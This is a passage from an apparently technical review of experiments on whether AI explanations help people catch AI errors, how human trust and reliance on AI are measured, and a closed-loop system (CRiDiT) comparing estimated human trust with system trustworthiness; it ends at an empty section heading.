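*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in judgements about used cars. The participants were 240 adults in Germany and Austria who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each looked at 16 listings and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the photographs and specifications, and half the participants also saw its written explanations. Three car experts determined the right answers, and the researchers selected listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

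Explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, entirely because participants agreed with the advice more often. The data are compatible with either an eight-point fall or a four-point rise in overriding wrong advice, so a large improvement in error detection is unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude a small one.

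The participants would have been right more often if they had always followed the advice. Even the most accurate group was right only 66.9% of the time, and more than two thirds of all overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Mishra and colleagues also showed half the participants two further verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. They balanced the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not these verdicts matched. A match was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but participants treated it as confirmation. On listings where the verdicts matched, showing them raised the share of right advice followed from 70.8% to 80.0% and lowered the share of wrong advice overridden from 37.5% to 25.0%. On listings where the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

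Conflicts between verdicts might well predict errors in a deployed system, as disagreement between networks did for the bleed detector. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, which would remove the false reassurance. They have not tested this, and their participants did not respond to conflicts without being told what the conflicts meant.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) also found that explanations written by language models made people rely more on AI, even when it was wrong, but did not make them more accurate.

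A field experiment at MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, produced a similar result with real applications. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals on health equity. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw only GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail a proposal, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Compared with recommendations alone, the rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions.

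An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), shows that the extra compliance occurred on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. Evaluators followed recommendations on these criteria 12 percentage points more often when the recommendations came with a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against facts in the application. The pattern was the same for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners.

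Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later, more critical version, in which recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject a proposal, and so turned down more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The paper attributes this to "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". The earlier abstract instead states that AI support outperformed unaided screening with or without explanations, but in both versions the rationales added nothing to the quality of decisions.

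The expert panel is an imperfect standard because nobody knows how the rejected ventures would have performed. The recommendations themselves may still be useful. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that its screening tool halved the time needed and maintained the quality of evaluation.

### An experiment in which people caught more errors

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, obtained a better result with logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). They divided 80 university students into four groups of 20, and each student answered ten hard questions with help from ChatGPT-5. They chose six questions that the model answered correctly and four that it got wrong. One group saw only the model's answer. The other three groups also saw the model's explanation, an expert's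 explanation or a probability for each option, respectively.

These questions have several options, so a student who rejects a wrong answer must still find the right one. Cohen and colleagues call this "recovery" and measure it as a share of the model's wrong answers.

| What students saw with the answer | Right answers followed | Recovery from wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
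| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations led students to follow more of its right answers and recover from more of its wrong ones, so they must have become better at telling the two apart. These students were 72.5% accurate, the only group to exceed the model's own accuracy of 60%. Their accuracy was 24 points higher than with the answer alone. Sixteen of those points came from following more right answers and eight from recovering from more wrong ones.

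However, the evidence on recovery is weak. Each group had 80 chances to recover (20 students with four wrong answers each), and the number of successes rose from 22 to 38, so even the best group left more than half of the model's mistakes uncorrected. A difference that large would be unlikely by chance if the 80 chances were independent, but every student saw the same four wrong answers, so a few explanations with obvious flaws could have produced much of the improvement. Cohen and colleagues also report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, so one of the two may be a copying error.

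Showing students the model's probabilities did not help much. These students followed fewer right answers than students who saw only the model's choice, and their overall accuracy was slightly lower. ChatGPT-5 had generated the probabilities when asked, and it often gave very high ones to wrong answers. Like some other confidence scores, they did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

### A visual task with a different result

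Cohen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with RAVEN puzzles, in which people work out a visual pattern and choose the missing panel from eight options. They divided 100 students into five groups and again fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences between them. Most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answer, and written explanations, heat maps and probabilities did not clearly add to it.

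Students who saw written explanations followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but recovered from only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw probabilities followed 75.8% and recovered from 37.5%. The test for differences in recovery across all four groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The groups also had different puzzles and AI systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on RAVEN puzzles. The results therefore can't show that probabilities are the better display.

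The results suggest that students did not use all the information in the probabilities. The researchers calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its first choice led its second by more than 10 percentage points, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. All of the improvement would have come from following more of the AI's right answers, since recovery would have fallen to 31.2%.

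In a smaller experiment, an AI's explanations made students more confident but not more accurate. Twenty-seven master's students each worked on RAVEN puzzles alone, then could revise their answers after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed almost the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation.

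### The average effect across studies

Individual experiments are small and use very different tasks, so a pooled estimate is a useful check on them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no support, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation in accuracy among participants was 11.5 percentage points, so a gain of 0.09 standard deviations would be about one percentage point.

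Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study for risk of bias, for example from unclear random assignment or excluding many participants after the experiment. The gain over AI advice alone was 0.05 in low-risk studies (not statistically significant), 0.11 in studies with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

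In Haag's analysis, the type of explanation made no significant difference. The estimates were 0.11 for explanations that show the importance of each feature, 0.07 for those that show similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals. The analysis did not include written rationales, so it does not contradict the LSAT result. It also measured overall accuracy, so the small gain could come entirely from people agreeing with the AI more often.

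### When an answer is easier to check than to find

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output, which would explain why most explanations help so little. In the paper's main example, an AI system reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path. Finding a path may require a long search, but a person can follow the drawn line in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check can confirm the system's answer but not refute it, because the maze may have a way out even if the drawn path is wrong.

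Highlighted words in a film review are much less useful. A system might wrongly classify a review as positive and highlight phrases that really are positive. The highlights look reasonable, but the reader still has to read the whole review to learn whether the writer liked the film. An explanation can also be wrong when the output is right, in which case the reader may reject a good answer or have to start over. Fok and Weld therefore consider it more important for an explanation of a single decision to be checkable than faithful.

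Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed verification. In the five cases where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence. This fits the theory closely, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, after the results had been published.

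Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, varied how much effort it took to check an AI's answers. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with a simulated AI system that sometimes made mistakes. Explanations led people to accept fewer wrong answers in harder mazes, but not in easy ones, which they could solve quickly themselves. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned more money.

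Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simplified calculation shows how this might work. Suppose the system is wrong in a share q of cases, a check catches a share d of the errors, and each error that gets through costs the person L. Leaving aside the work of correcting an error, checking is worthwhile if its cost c satisfies

c < q · d · L.

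Suppose an error does as much harm as losing 20 minutes of work, and a check catches half of the system's errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the check is worth at most one minute of a person's time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to six seconds. As systems improve, people therefore have less reason to do any check that isn't very quick.

An explanation can lower c by making the check easier. A fluent explanation may also make people underestimate q and so check less. This would account for experiments in which explanations increased agreement without improving error detection, though none of them measured how likely participants thought an error was.

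People may also have reasons to avoid explanations. In an experiment with simulated lending decisions, Chan (2026, *Preference for Explainable AI*) found that participants whose bonuses depended on repayment sought the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations even when these would have made their decisions more accurate.

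### How well the theory fits the newer experiments

The used-car result fits the theory. The explanations gave reasons for the model's assessment of a price but no new evidence about the car, and judging those reasons required much the same knowledge as judging the price. At MIT Solve, rationales increased compliance for subjective criteria, where there was no fact to check, but not for objective ones. This contrast is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated studies because both kinds of criteria were in the same experiment. However, it shows a difference in compliance, not in how many errors the evaluators caught.

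*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) separates an explanation from the material needed to check it. In the study, 208 online participants saw eight claims, each with an AI verdict of true or false. Half the verdicts were wrong. They could use the verdict or ask for more research, and all of them could open two source documents beside the claim. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of the AI's uncertainty, and a third saw neither.

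Participants used 73.4% of the right verdicts and only 35.7% of the wrong ones, and the explanations had no detectable effect on either figure. People could already tell many right verdicts from wrong ones by reading the sources. Those who saw explanations opened all the documents 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those who didn't. This did not measurably worsen their decisions, perhaps because many still read at least one document.

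In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people opened links to outside sources. Putting the sources inside the interface probably made checking easy enough for more people to do it. But the conditions were favourable, because participants had up to five minutes per claim and could ask for more research without having to do it, while people with a queue of real claims would have to do that research themselves.

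The LSAT result fits only if comparing a written argument with the passage on the screen takes students less effort than working out the answer. But Fok and Weld had classified an earlier experiment with written rationales for logical reasoning as one in which people could not verify the answer. Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier work, and these helped less than the model's explanations.

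One possible reason is that ChatGPT-5 explained every answer option. Fok and Weld had predicted this would matter. In their example, a person must decide which of three exits from a maze is closest. Seeing only a path to the recommended exit does not help much, because the person still has to search for shorter paths to the other two. Seeing paths to all three would make the comparison easy. An LSAT student faces a similar problem, since an argument for option B can sound good until the student sees the argument for C. Cohen and colleagues did not compare explanations of one option with explanations of all of them, so this reason remains a guess.

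The RAVEN result is harder to explain, because a student should be able to test a model's stated rule against the rows of the puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes had trouble even counting the shapes, so some of its mistakes should have been easy to see. Cohen and colleagues suggest that students had difficulty translating words into visual relations. An explanation can therefore be hard to verify even when the task is easy to verify in principle.

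Low recovery also does not prove that the students failed to notice errors, because they solved only about a quarter of the puzzles without AI. Even if they had recognised every wrong answer and then solved the puzzle at their usual rate, they would have recovered from only about 25% of the errors. Probabilities and explanations of every option give information about the alternatives, so they may help people find the right answer as well as reject the wrong one. A recovery rate does not separate the two effects.

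The theory would be more convincing if researchers measured how long it takes to check an explanation before they tested its effects. Otherwise, they can too easily call an explanation checkable because it worked. The maze studies avoid this problem by setting the difficulty in advance, but unlike most professional decisions, a maze has a definite answer that anyone can see.

### Making people think first

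Another approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which are interface features that make people think before accepting an output. For example, the interface may ask for the person's own answer before showing the AI's, or make them wait for the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people accepted fewer wrong recommendations with these features than when they were simply shown explanations.

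People tended to perform best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a product team that relied on user ratings would probably remove the ones that worked. The designs also helped people with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, more than they helped other people, who may need more help.

Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing functions also reduced acceptance of right recommendations. This loss can easily cancel the benefit of catching more errors. If a system is right 80% of the time on a task with two answers, it gives four right outputs for every wrong one, so a one-point fall in the share of right outputs that people follow cancels a four-point rise in the share of wrong outputs they override. Forcing functions can still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong output does much more harm than rejecting a right one, as when a patient would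 be sent home because of a wrong "no bleed" result.

The RAVEN experiment with 27 students shows a limit of asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. When the AI disagreed with them, the least confident students adopted its answer 81.8% of the time, and the most confident 35.9%. Committing to an answer first can protect a person from bad advice, but only if their confidence is justified, because a confident student who was wrong had as much reason to ignore the AI as one who was right.

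Fok and Weld describe a related design in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one. This keeps the person involved in the decision and resembles the explanations that worked on the LSAT. But it takes more time and effort, so it suits a radiologist with a few minutes per scan only if the evidence is very quick to check.

### What people learn from outcomes

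People could learn which explanations to distrust if they found out afterwards which outputs had been wrong, but the participants in these experiments had little chance to do so. Mishra and colleagues gave no feedback on outcomes, and neither Warren and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues describe giving any after each item. The car buyers who treated matching verdicts as confirmation therefore never saw that the advice was wrong just as often when the verdicts matched. Mishra and colleagues note that people change how much they rely on a system as they observe its accuracy, so experienced users might respond differently.

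A short experiment with feedback might not settle whether people can learn to recognize bad explanations. Each car buyer saw 16 listings, four of them with wrong advice, which is very few examples to learn from. A user of a system that is wrong 2% of the time would need about 200 cases to encounter four errors, and would learn of all four only if someone established the right answer in every case.

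At work, people often get feedback on only some of their decisions. An evaluator at MIT Solve may later learn that a proposal they advanced has failed, but will seldom learn that one they rejected would have succeeded. The rationales in that experiment mainly increased rejections, so the errors they led to are the ones evaluators are least likely to discover.

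## How human trust and reliance are measured

Researchers ask people how much they trust a system, record what those people do with its outputs, and sometimes measure bodily signals such as heart rate. To be useful while people work, a measure has to be taken often enough to catch a change in trust. It also can't depend on knowing which outputs are right, because nobody knows that yet.

### Questionnaires

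In a trust questionnaire, people rate statements about a system or estimate how well it performs. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) used two questionnaires with people who had worked with a robot. One asks what percentage of the time the robot was reliable. The other includes statements such as "The way the robot moved made me feel uneasy". A robot that moves smoothly but makes many mistakes could do badly on the first and well on the second, so trust scores from different questionnaires are not interchangeable.

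People usually answer questions about their trust before or after a session, and a single answer about an hour's work can miss a brief loss of trust. Researchers can also ask more often, as Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) did in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, where people gave a trust rating from 1 to 10 after every delivery in a simulated hospital. However, frequent questions disrupt the work, as Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*.

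Self-reported trust can also reflect things other than a system's performance. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, that people may report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. Radiologists in Del Gaizo and colleagues' survey similarly said they trusted the bleed detector far more when it matched their own reading.

### Behaviour

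Software can record behaviour in every case without interrupting anyone. It can log whether a person accepts an output, changes an earlier answer or opens the evidence, and how long they take. Any of these behaviours can change for reasons unrelated to trust.

People may accept an output for reasons other than trust, such as having already reached the same conclusion or being in a hurry. Checking seems a more direct sign of distrust. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* mentions earlier hints that people who trust automation more look at it less. But effort and stakes also affect how much people check.

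Response time is hard to interpret because its meaning can change with the situation. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 people diagnosed an invented disease from 40 images of virtual creatures, with AI advice that was wrong for 12 of the images. One group read that the disease was mild and expected a £1.50 bonus. The other read that it was life-threatening, expected £4.50 and had a stricter accuracy target.

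Johnson looked at cases where a participant's original diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. With low stakes, each standard deviation of extra time roughly tripled the odds that participants kept the right diagnosis. With high stakes, this relationship disappeared. Johnson concludes that people under pressure deferred more to wrong advice as they took longer, but the estimates multiply to about 1 (3.09 × 0.32), which suggests that time made no difference. Either way, software that treated a long pause as a sign of careful checking would have been wrong about the high-stakes group.

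### Physiological signals

Sensors can record heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and the brain's electrical activity many times a second, without the person having to answer questions. *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in teams of people and robots, cites a proposal by Hu and colleagues to classify trust and distrust from brain activity and skin conductance.

None of these signals is specific to trust. A radiologist's heart rate may rise because they doubt a mark, because the patient is critically ill or because they have just climbed the stairs. A classifier also needs examples labelled as trust or distrust. If researchers create distrust by making the system fail, the classifier may learn to recognise the stress of handling a failure. It would then raise an alarm on a busy shift even if trust had not changed.

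### Agreement and appropriate reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement:

agreement = (final decisions that match the system's output) / (all decisions).

If people give their own answer before seeing the system's, researchers can also calculate the switch fraction:

switch fraction = (changes to the system's answer) / (initial disagreements).

Neither formula includes whether an answer was right. In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that do. In the notation below, n is a number of decisions, and the three digits stand for the person's initial answer, the system's answer and the person's final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of initial errors that people correct when the system's advice is right:

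RAIR = n₀₁₁ / (n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀).

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right initial answers that people keep when the advice is wrong:

RSR = n₁₀₁ / (n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀).

Reliance is fully appropriate when both equal 1. Here is an invented example in which two people each make 20 decisions with two possible answers:

| Initial answer | System's answer | Final answer | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
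| right | right | right | 12 | 12 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |
| wrong | right | right | 1 | 3 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 2 | 0 |
| right | wrong | right | 1 | 3 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | 0 |

Person A and person B both agree with the system in 17 of 20 decisions (85%) and switch in three of six disagreements (50%), so agreement and switching rates alone cannot tell them apart. But person A has a RAIR and an RSR of 1/3, and their accuracy falls from 75% before the advice to 70% after it. Person B has a RAIR and an RSR of 1, and their accuracy rises from 75% to 90%.

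Only six of the 20 decisions count toward the two rates, so a different choice by person A in any one of those six would change one of the rates by a third. Researchers therefore need many decisions, especially if people and the system usually agree from the start.

They also need the participant's answer before seeing the AI's, which 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed by Raees and Papangelis collected. But asking for an answer first is also a cognitive forcing function, meaning it prompts people to think for themselves, so reliance in such an experiment may be better than in a workplace where the system's answer is already on the screen. Johnson avoided this by having participants diagnose all the images without AI, then again in a different order with it. But people sometimes change their minds between rounds for reasons unrelated to the advice.

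The most serious limitation for run-time use is that calculating either rate requires knowing the right answers. A hospital can calculate both rates months later for scans with a confirmed diagnosis, but when the scans are read it can observe only agreement and switching. Raees and Papangelis add that generative AI often produces outputs with no single right answer, and measures for such outputs are much less developed.

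For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final − initial| / |advice − initial|.

Someone who values a car at $10,000, sees an AI estimate of $14,000 and settles on $13,000 gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.75. Like the switch fraction, this weight measures how far the advice moved them, whether or not it moved them closer to the truth.

### What agreement missed in four medical studies

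Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, compared agreement with measures of influence in four studies of medical diagnosis. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 clinicians. In each study, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. Three of the four AI systems were simulated.

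Their influence index is

influence = α(final, AI) − α(initial, AI),

where α is a measure of agreement corrected for chance. If clinicians already agreed with the AI before seeing its answer and did not change their minds, the index is zero, however high the final agreement.

| Study | Final agreement with AI | Diagnoses changed to match AI | Influence index | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
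| Endoscopy videos | 81% | 7% | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| Electrocardiograms | 79% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Spine X-rays | 72% | 19% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Knee MRI scans | 71% | 3% | 0.00 | 0.28 |

Agreement was almost the same for X-rays and MRI scans, but the AI changed many more diagnoses in the X-ray study. In the MRI study, the radiologists were 79% accurate on their own and the AI was 80% accurate. If their errors were independent and each question had two possible answers, the two would agree in about 67% of cases even if the AI had no influence on the radiologists (0.79 × 0.80 + 0.21 × 0.20). The observed 71% is only slightly higher.

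High agreement therefore hid under-reliance in the MRI study. When the radiologists' initial answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own answer six or seven times as often as they corrected it. They rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. A hospital that measured only agreement might conclude that its radiologists were making good use of the tool.

The individual figures should be read with caution. The high influence index in the X-ray study is based on 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 images. The overall index for MRI is zero, but Campagner and colleagues also split the study by the radiologists' specialisation and the type of AI support. All four groups had positive values, from 0.04 to 0.15, so it is safer to conclude that the AI support had little influence than that it had none.

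The appropriate reliance scores in the table are also harder to interpret than RAIR and RSR. When the clinician and the AI are both right from the start, the case counts as appropriate only if the clinician becomes more confident. A radiologist who is already completely sure can't become more confident, so such cases lower the score even though the radiologist did nothing wrong. They may partly explain the low MRI figure.

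### How closely stated trust follows reliance

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviews studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so those who reported more trust did not necessarily rely on the system more. Raees and Papangelis go further and conclude that trust ratings do not show whether reliance is appropriate. They support this with definitions and individual experiments, and do not calculate a combined correlation.

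In Johnson's experiment, median trust was 3.38 in both groups, but participants in the high-stakes group made more wrong diagnoses when the AI was wrong. From a questionnaire alone, the stakes would have appeared to make no difference.

People's reliance on a system can differ from their trust in it, partly because reliance also depends on other factors. The dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) includes among these the system's accuracy, the difficulty of the task, previous experience and self-confidence. A radiologist who thinks a detector is right 90% of the time may still override it if they think their own accuracy is 95%. A single trust score also can't explain why the same person accepts one output and rejects the next.

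### Trust and responsibility in a price experiment

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and reliance in the same 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could revise their own. About half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to that answer. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that only half its answers were right, and participants received no feedback.

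Stated trust correlated with the number of switches to wrong advice (0.263) and to right advice (0.174), accounting for about 7% and 3% of the variation between people. People who trusted the AI more switched slightly more often whether the advice was right or wrong, with no sign that they were better at choosing when to switch.

The experiment also tested how explanations might affect reliance. Participants who saw them rated the AI as more transparent. Perceived transparency was then related to switches to wrong advice in three ways:

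| Path from perceived transparency to wrong switches | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through holding the AI more responsible for the outcome | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

People who found the AI more transparent followed less wrong advice than people who trusted it equally and held it equally responsible. But they also tended to trust it more and hold it more responsible, and both were associated with following more wrong advice. Together, these two effects outweighed the first, so people who found the AI more transparent followed more wrong advice overall. None of the separate paths to following right advice was statistically significant.

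If this account is correct, two interfaces could produce the same trust score but different behaviour, because one makes users feel less responsible. A study that measured only trust would miss this difference. However, Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned only the explanations. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility after finishing the task, so people who had often followed the AI may have reported more trust to justify doing so. Transparency and trust were also strongly correlated (0.774), so their effects are hard to separate. The correlation between explanations and wrong switches was 0.105, small enough to be due to chance.

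### Estimating trust continuously

A continuous trust model estimates a person's current trust from what has happened so far, which reduces the need to ask them. According to *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018), an early model by Lee and Moray calculated trust from previous trust, the robot's performance and faults. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues note in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (2023) that most work over the following decades was conceptual and often involved components that are hard to measure.

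Xu and Dudek's Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model (OPTIMo), an important step towards real-time trust estimates in robotics, treats trust as a hidden quantity and updates the probability of each possible level as evidence arrives. *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists OPTIMo's inputs as the robot's success or failure, the person's interventions, their reports of changes in trust, and their occasional trust ratings between 0 and 1. The last two are self-reports, so the model still depends partly on asking people about their trust.

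Williams and colleagues built a newer model that allows people to lose trust faster than they gain it. In simplified form, trust T changes at each step k according to

Tₖ₊₁ = a·Tₖ + b·Pₖ + c,

where P is the system's performance and a, b and c have different values for good and poor performance. Suppose trust on a scale of 100 becomes 0.7T after a poor result and 0.9T + 10 after a good one. A single poor result lowers trust from 80 to 56, and it then takes eight good results to bring it back above 80. Williams and colleagues fitted their model to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors by a team of robots. They also grouped people with similar responses, so that a new user might need to answer only a few questions before the model could use the values for the right group.

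Mangalindan and colleagues inferred trust from a choice. In each of 60 trials, participants either let a robot deliver medicine by itself or steered it by remote control. The model assumes that trust is either high or low. For simple deliveries, it estimated that people with high trust always let the robot work alone, while people with low trust did so 51% of the time. If the model starts with a 50% probability of high trust and the person lets the robot work alone, the new probability is

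(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.51) = 66%.

A successful delivery then raises the estimate to 73%. After a failure, the estimate falls to 58% if the robot denies making a mistake and to 46% if the robot apologises and promises to do better. The robot's success rate was 75% throughout, so in this model a message unrelated to reliability can change trust. These estimates come from only 16 people.

The choice to use the robot also depended on the scoring. Participants earned 30 points for steering it themselves. If they let it work alone, they gained 50 points for a success and lost 100 for a failure, which averages 12.5 points at a success rate of 75%. Letting it work alone would earn more than steering it only if the success rate were above about 87%. Someone who judged the robot's reliability perfectly therefore had good reason to steer it, but under the model, that choice would indicate low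 trust.

Mangalindan and colleagues found that their trust estimates corresponded to participants' ratings from 1 to 10. This is the usual kind of validation, and it is appropriate if the aim is to predict what people would say about their trust. It doesn't show that the estimates follow the system's actual error rate, which the experiment could not test because the robot's reliability never changed. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) used estimated trust to plan a robot's actions, but the robot always succeeded in its experiments.

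### What a fair test would require

To test whether trust rises and falls with a system's reliability, researchers would have to change that reliability by a known amount at a known time. For example, they could make the system right in 90% of the first 100 cases, 60% of the next 100 and 90% of the last 100, without telling participants. Other participants should experience the changes in a different order, because trust may also drift as people become tired or more familiar with the task.

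The researchers would record reliance in every case and ask for a brief trust rating at intervals. A comparison group that never gave ratings would show whether asking for them changed behaviour. To test a model's estimates as well, the researchers would need people whose data had not been used to fit the model, and would compare the estimates with both the ratings and the known error rate.

They would also have to allow for a delay, since people can't respond to a change before they have evidence of it. Suppose an ideal observer learns the outcome of every case and knows that accuracy is either 90% or 60%. If accuracy drops to 60%, the observer will typically need about ten cases to reach odds of 20 to 1 that it has dropped. People who seldom learn the outcomes will need many more. In the invented example of asymmetric trust, trust took eight good results to recover from a single failure.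 A rating taken after three would make trust look unresponsive to reliability when it was still recovering.

Stated trust is less useful as a measure at work the longer it takes to reflect a change in the system's accuracy. If accuracy drops from 90% to 60% and stated trust takes 50 cases to adjust, a person will see about 20 errors in that time, compared with about 5 at the earlier accuracy.

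## Comparing human trust with system trustworthiness during use

Whether someone over-trusts a system depends on its reliability as well as on their trust. Some researchers have therefore built closed loops that estimate both sides while people work. One number, M, estimates the system's trustworthiness, and another, H, estimates the person's trust. The loop acts when the gap between them,

Δ = H − M,

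passes a threshold τ. A gap above τ counts as over-trust and a gap below −τ as under-trust. The loop then warns the person or changes what the system does, recalculates both numbers and checks again.

Comparing human trust with system trustworthiness requires accurate estimates of both. If the estimate of trustworthiness stays high when the system starts making mistakes, a person who rightly loses trust will appear to trust the system too little.

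In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a loop of this kind around a chatbot to find out where such a design fails. They published the loop's formulas, a trace of one session and a list of the faults they found.

### Calculating M from conflicting evidence

CRiDiT calculates M with Dempster-Shafer theory, which divides a total belief mass of 1 among possible conclusions. Here, some of the mass goes to "trustworthy", some to "untrustworthy" and the rest to "either", for evidence that does not settle the question. Belief in trustworthiness is the mass on "trustworthy" alone. Plausibility is that mass plus the mass on "either", so it is the most that the evidence leaves open. This is a technical term, unrelated to plausibility checks or to how reasonable an explanation sounds. M is the midpoint of the two:

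M = (belief + plausibility) / 2.

Every session started with a mass of 0.85 on "trustworthy", 0 on "untrustworthy" and 0.15 on "either". Belief was therefore 0.85 and plausibility 1.0, which gives an M of 0.925.

New evidence can contradict the old. The usual method for combining them, Dempster's rule, multiplies the masses from two sources, discards the part on which they contradict each other and scales up the rest. This can give very wrong results when the sources conflict strongly. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* gives a well-known example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One source puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on C, while the other puts 0.9 on B and 0.1 on C. They agree only on C, with a mass of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.99 and scales C up to 1, which makes C certain even though each source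 gave it only 0.1.

CRiDiT instead uses a rule called PCR5, which returns each piece of conflicting mass to the conclusions that conflict, in proportion to the masses assigned to them. *Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rules for Information Fusion* reports that in Zadeh's example, PCR5 gives A and B 0.486 each and C 0.028.

The choice of rule strongly affects M. Under CRiDiT's settings, the most severe negative event assigns about 0.05 to "trustworthy", 0.50 to "untrustworthy" and 0.44 to "either". Combining it with the starting masses puts about 0.43 (0.85 × 0.504) in conflict. Dempster's rule would lower M from 0.925 to about 0.81, while PCR5 lowers it to about 0.73. PCR5 therefore retains more of the negative evidence, but 0.73 is not necessarily right, because Ding and colleagues chose the masses to produce believable behaviour in pilot sessions and did not derive them from data.

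The midpoint M also doesn't show how much evidence there is. M is 0.5 both for a system about which nothing is known, with all its mass on "either", and for a system with equally strong evidence for and against it, with 0.5 on each side. The first system needs testing, while users of the second already have evidence that should worry them.

### Calculating H from decisions and ratings

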